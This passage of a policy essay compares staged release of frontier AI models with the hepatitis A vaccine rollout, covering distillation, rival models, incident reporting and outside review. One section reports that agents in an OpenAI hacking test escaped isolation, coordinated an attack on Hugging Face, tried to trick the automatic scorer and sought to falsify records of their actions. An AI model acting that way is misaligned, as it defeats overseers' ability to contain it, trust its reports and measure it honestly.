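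The agencies also said Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three months earlier, and the model was unavailable for almost three weeks of that time. Its safeguards were supposed to pass distillation requests to a weaker model, so if the agencies are right, the safeguards missed a lot of them.

Fable 5 also passed hacking requests to the weaker model, so Moonshot probably got more of its general skills than its hacking skills. Kimi K3's weaker results on offensive tasks fit this explanation. This is only partly reassuring, because Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and a company that copies those improvements may get some of the hacking ability too.

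Theft is another risk. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer, accusing him of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

A rival can also reach the same ability independently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview. Verified users had GPT-5.5 by 7 May, a month after Anthropic announced the restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI's safeguards still limited what ordinary customers could do with GPT-5.5, but Anthropic could no longer decide alone who had this level of ability. Open-weight models usually follow some months later, and nobody controls who can use them.

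Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, argued that distilled models may not keep their abilities as American companies get better at detecting distillation. The three agencies suggested looking for signs such as new accounts that immediately run at their maximum allowance. They also recommended that companies share information with each other and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm an honest customer who was wrongly suspected. Better detection might protect the next model, but it cannot retrieve answers that a rival has already collected.

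Restriction can still help, because a head start only has to last until defenders finish their most important repairs. But a developer should plan each phase on the assumption that someone else will soon have a similar model.

### Opponents who adapt

After 2016, hepatitis A spread among adults whom the vaccine had not reached, but nobody directed it at them. Human attackers can choose their targets and change their methods when they learn about a rollout. They may rush to attack before defenders fix flaws, or study new patches for clues to the flaws they fix. According to the US agencies, the companies accused of distillation also adapted, by checking the quality of the answers they received for signs of countermeasures.

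This affects even the announcement of who comes first. ACIP could publish its list of eleven states without helping the virus spread, but a list of hospitals still waiting for a defensive AI tool would help a ransomware gang. Developers and governments can publish the rules for getting access but have good reason to keep some of the resulting lists private.

Other parts of public health have more experience with threats that change. Flu viruses evolve, so health agencies monitor them and update the vaccine every year. That routine is probably a better guide for AI than the hepatitis A programme, in which much the same vaccine has worked for three decades. Even so, people who misuse AI can change their methods in response to public announcements, which flu viruses cannot do.

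### Counting the harm

Doctors and laboratories in every US state report hepatitis A cases, and a blood test confirms the diagnosis. The CDC estimated that in 1997 officials heard about only one infection in six. The count was still good enough to guide policy, because officials collected it in much the same way each year and knew each state's population.

AI developers are starting to have reporting duties too. Companies that have signed the European Union's code must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that cover incident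 reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states.

The public will see much less of this information than it sees about hepatitis A. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The state must start issuing annual anonymised reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These will be useful, but may not let readers compare organisations that had early access with those that did not.

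Developers can also report only what they know. A hospital may never find out whether the people who broke into its systems used AI, let alone which model. Investigators have no equivalent of the blood test for hepatitis A. A rise in reports could mean more attacks, better detection or greater willingness to report.

CDC could estimate how many hepatitis A cases were missing from its counts, so it did not need every patient to see a doctor. Governments could do something similar by thoroughly investigating a few hundred randomly chosen computer break-ins each year. For each, they would try to determine whether the attackers used AI, whether a patch already existed for the flaw, and whether the victim had early access to a defensive model. Some cases would remain unclear, but a random sample would be much more informative than a list of the break-ins that companies noticed.

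### A decision-maker that does not sell the product

The FDA and ACIP do not profit from the vaccines they judge, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decide for themselves who may use the models they sell. The vaccine system is a useful precedent because it separates the decision from the sale without requiring the government to do all the research. Vaccine makers supply much of the evidence, and outsiders examine it. AI companies could likewise run most of their own tests and submit the results for outside review.

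Some governments are moving in this direction. In November 2026, California announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

Officials can bypass an outside body, as they bypassed ACIP in January 2026, so having one does not guarantee good decisions. But the medical groups that sued could argue that officials had ignored an established procedure. A hospital that Anthropic turned down for early access to Mythos would have had no comparable procedure to cite.

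### Harm before any release

Staged release can only limit dangers that begin when someone outside the company gets the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the break-in. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from another group, Redwood Research.

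They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how an automatic system scored the test so they could trick it into passing them. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions.

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover, and the data lacked a small part of the agents' activity. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools they considered unreliable. The exact numbers could therefore be somewhat wrong, but the central finding is not in dispute.

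According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, put its share of the activity at roughly 5%. Choosing the first customers more carefully could not have prevented the break-in, because no customer was involved.

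Vaccine production is only loosely parallel to AI development. A factory that grows live hepatitis A virus could have an accident, but the finished vaccine cannot infect anyone while it is in storage. The relevant precedent is therefore the FDA's inspection of factories, which has little to do with the phased rollout. For AI, this would mean checking how a company contains its models while it trains and tests them. California already requires large developers to give the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are a weaker check than an inspection because the companies write them themselves.

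### Restriction as quarantine

Ee and Kraprayoon's Covid-19 analogy, in which restricted access is a quarantine and defensive tools are the vaccine, avoids some of these difficulties. Nobody needs to stop people from copying these tools. If a tool only installs patches, each extra copy protects more computers and makes them less likely to help spread an attack.

Few useful tools are as harmless as a vaccine. A program that finds software flaws so that people can repair them may also help someone exploit them, so the safest counterpart to a vaccine is the patch rather than the program that finds the flaw.

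The quarantine half of the analogy is weaker. Quarantine works best when officials can find carriers before they infect many others. This is difficult with hepatitis A because infectiousness peaks before jaundice appears, and CDC noted that most patients who go to hospital arrive after that peak. Anthropic was in a better position in April because it had recognised the danger before any public release. But restricting the original model achieves less once rivals or distillers have something similar, just as isolating a patient achieves less once they have infected others.

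Restriction also keeps the model from many people who would have used it to protect themselves. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restriction delays other benefits, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with advanced AI and those without it.

Hepatitis A had its own temporary measure, immune globulin. An injection within two weeks of exposure was more than 85% effective at preventing the disease. Health departments gave preventive treatment to an average of 11 contacts of each patient. In the communities with the highest rates, however, CDC reported that widespread use of immune globulin had done little to control outbreaks. Vaccinating most of the children did stop them. The parallel isn't exact, because immune globulin protected the people who received it, while restricting AI capabilities is meant to hold attackers back. But it supports Ee and Kraprayoon's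 main argument that gaining time is of little use unless lasting protection follows.

The vaccine analogy also suggests a clearer way to end a phase. A developer could measure what share of important systems have fixes installed for the flaws its model found, and widen access when that share reaches a target announced in advance. Anthropic did not do this before releasing Fable 5. The developer would also need a deadline for ending the phase, because attackers might get an equivalent model before defenders reached the target.

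### What carries over

The table sorts features of the vaccine's history by how well they carry over to AI.

| Feature of the vaccine's history | Does it transfer? | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators approve major changes before distribution | Yes | New tests after further training, weaker safeguards or other major changes |
| Someone other than the seller decides | Yes | An outside body judges the developer's test results |
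| Early recipients reveal problems | With changes | Early users can reveal faults, but skilled testers have to stand in for attackers |
| One person's protection helps others | With changes | Wide distribution of patches, with tighter limits on tools that can attack |
| Officials count cases | With changes | Thorough investigation of a random sample of incidents |
| Officials publish who comes first | With changes | Public rules for access, but no public list of organisations still unprotected |
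| Nobody needs to keep the product from other people | No | Plans that assume copies and rival models will appear |
| The threat does not respond to announcements | No | Regular reviews as attackers change their methods |
| The finished product is harmless in storage | No | Checks on how developers contain models before release |
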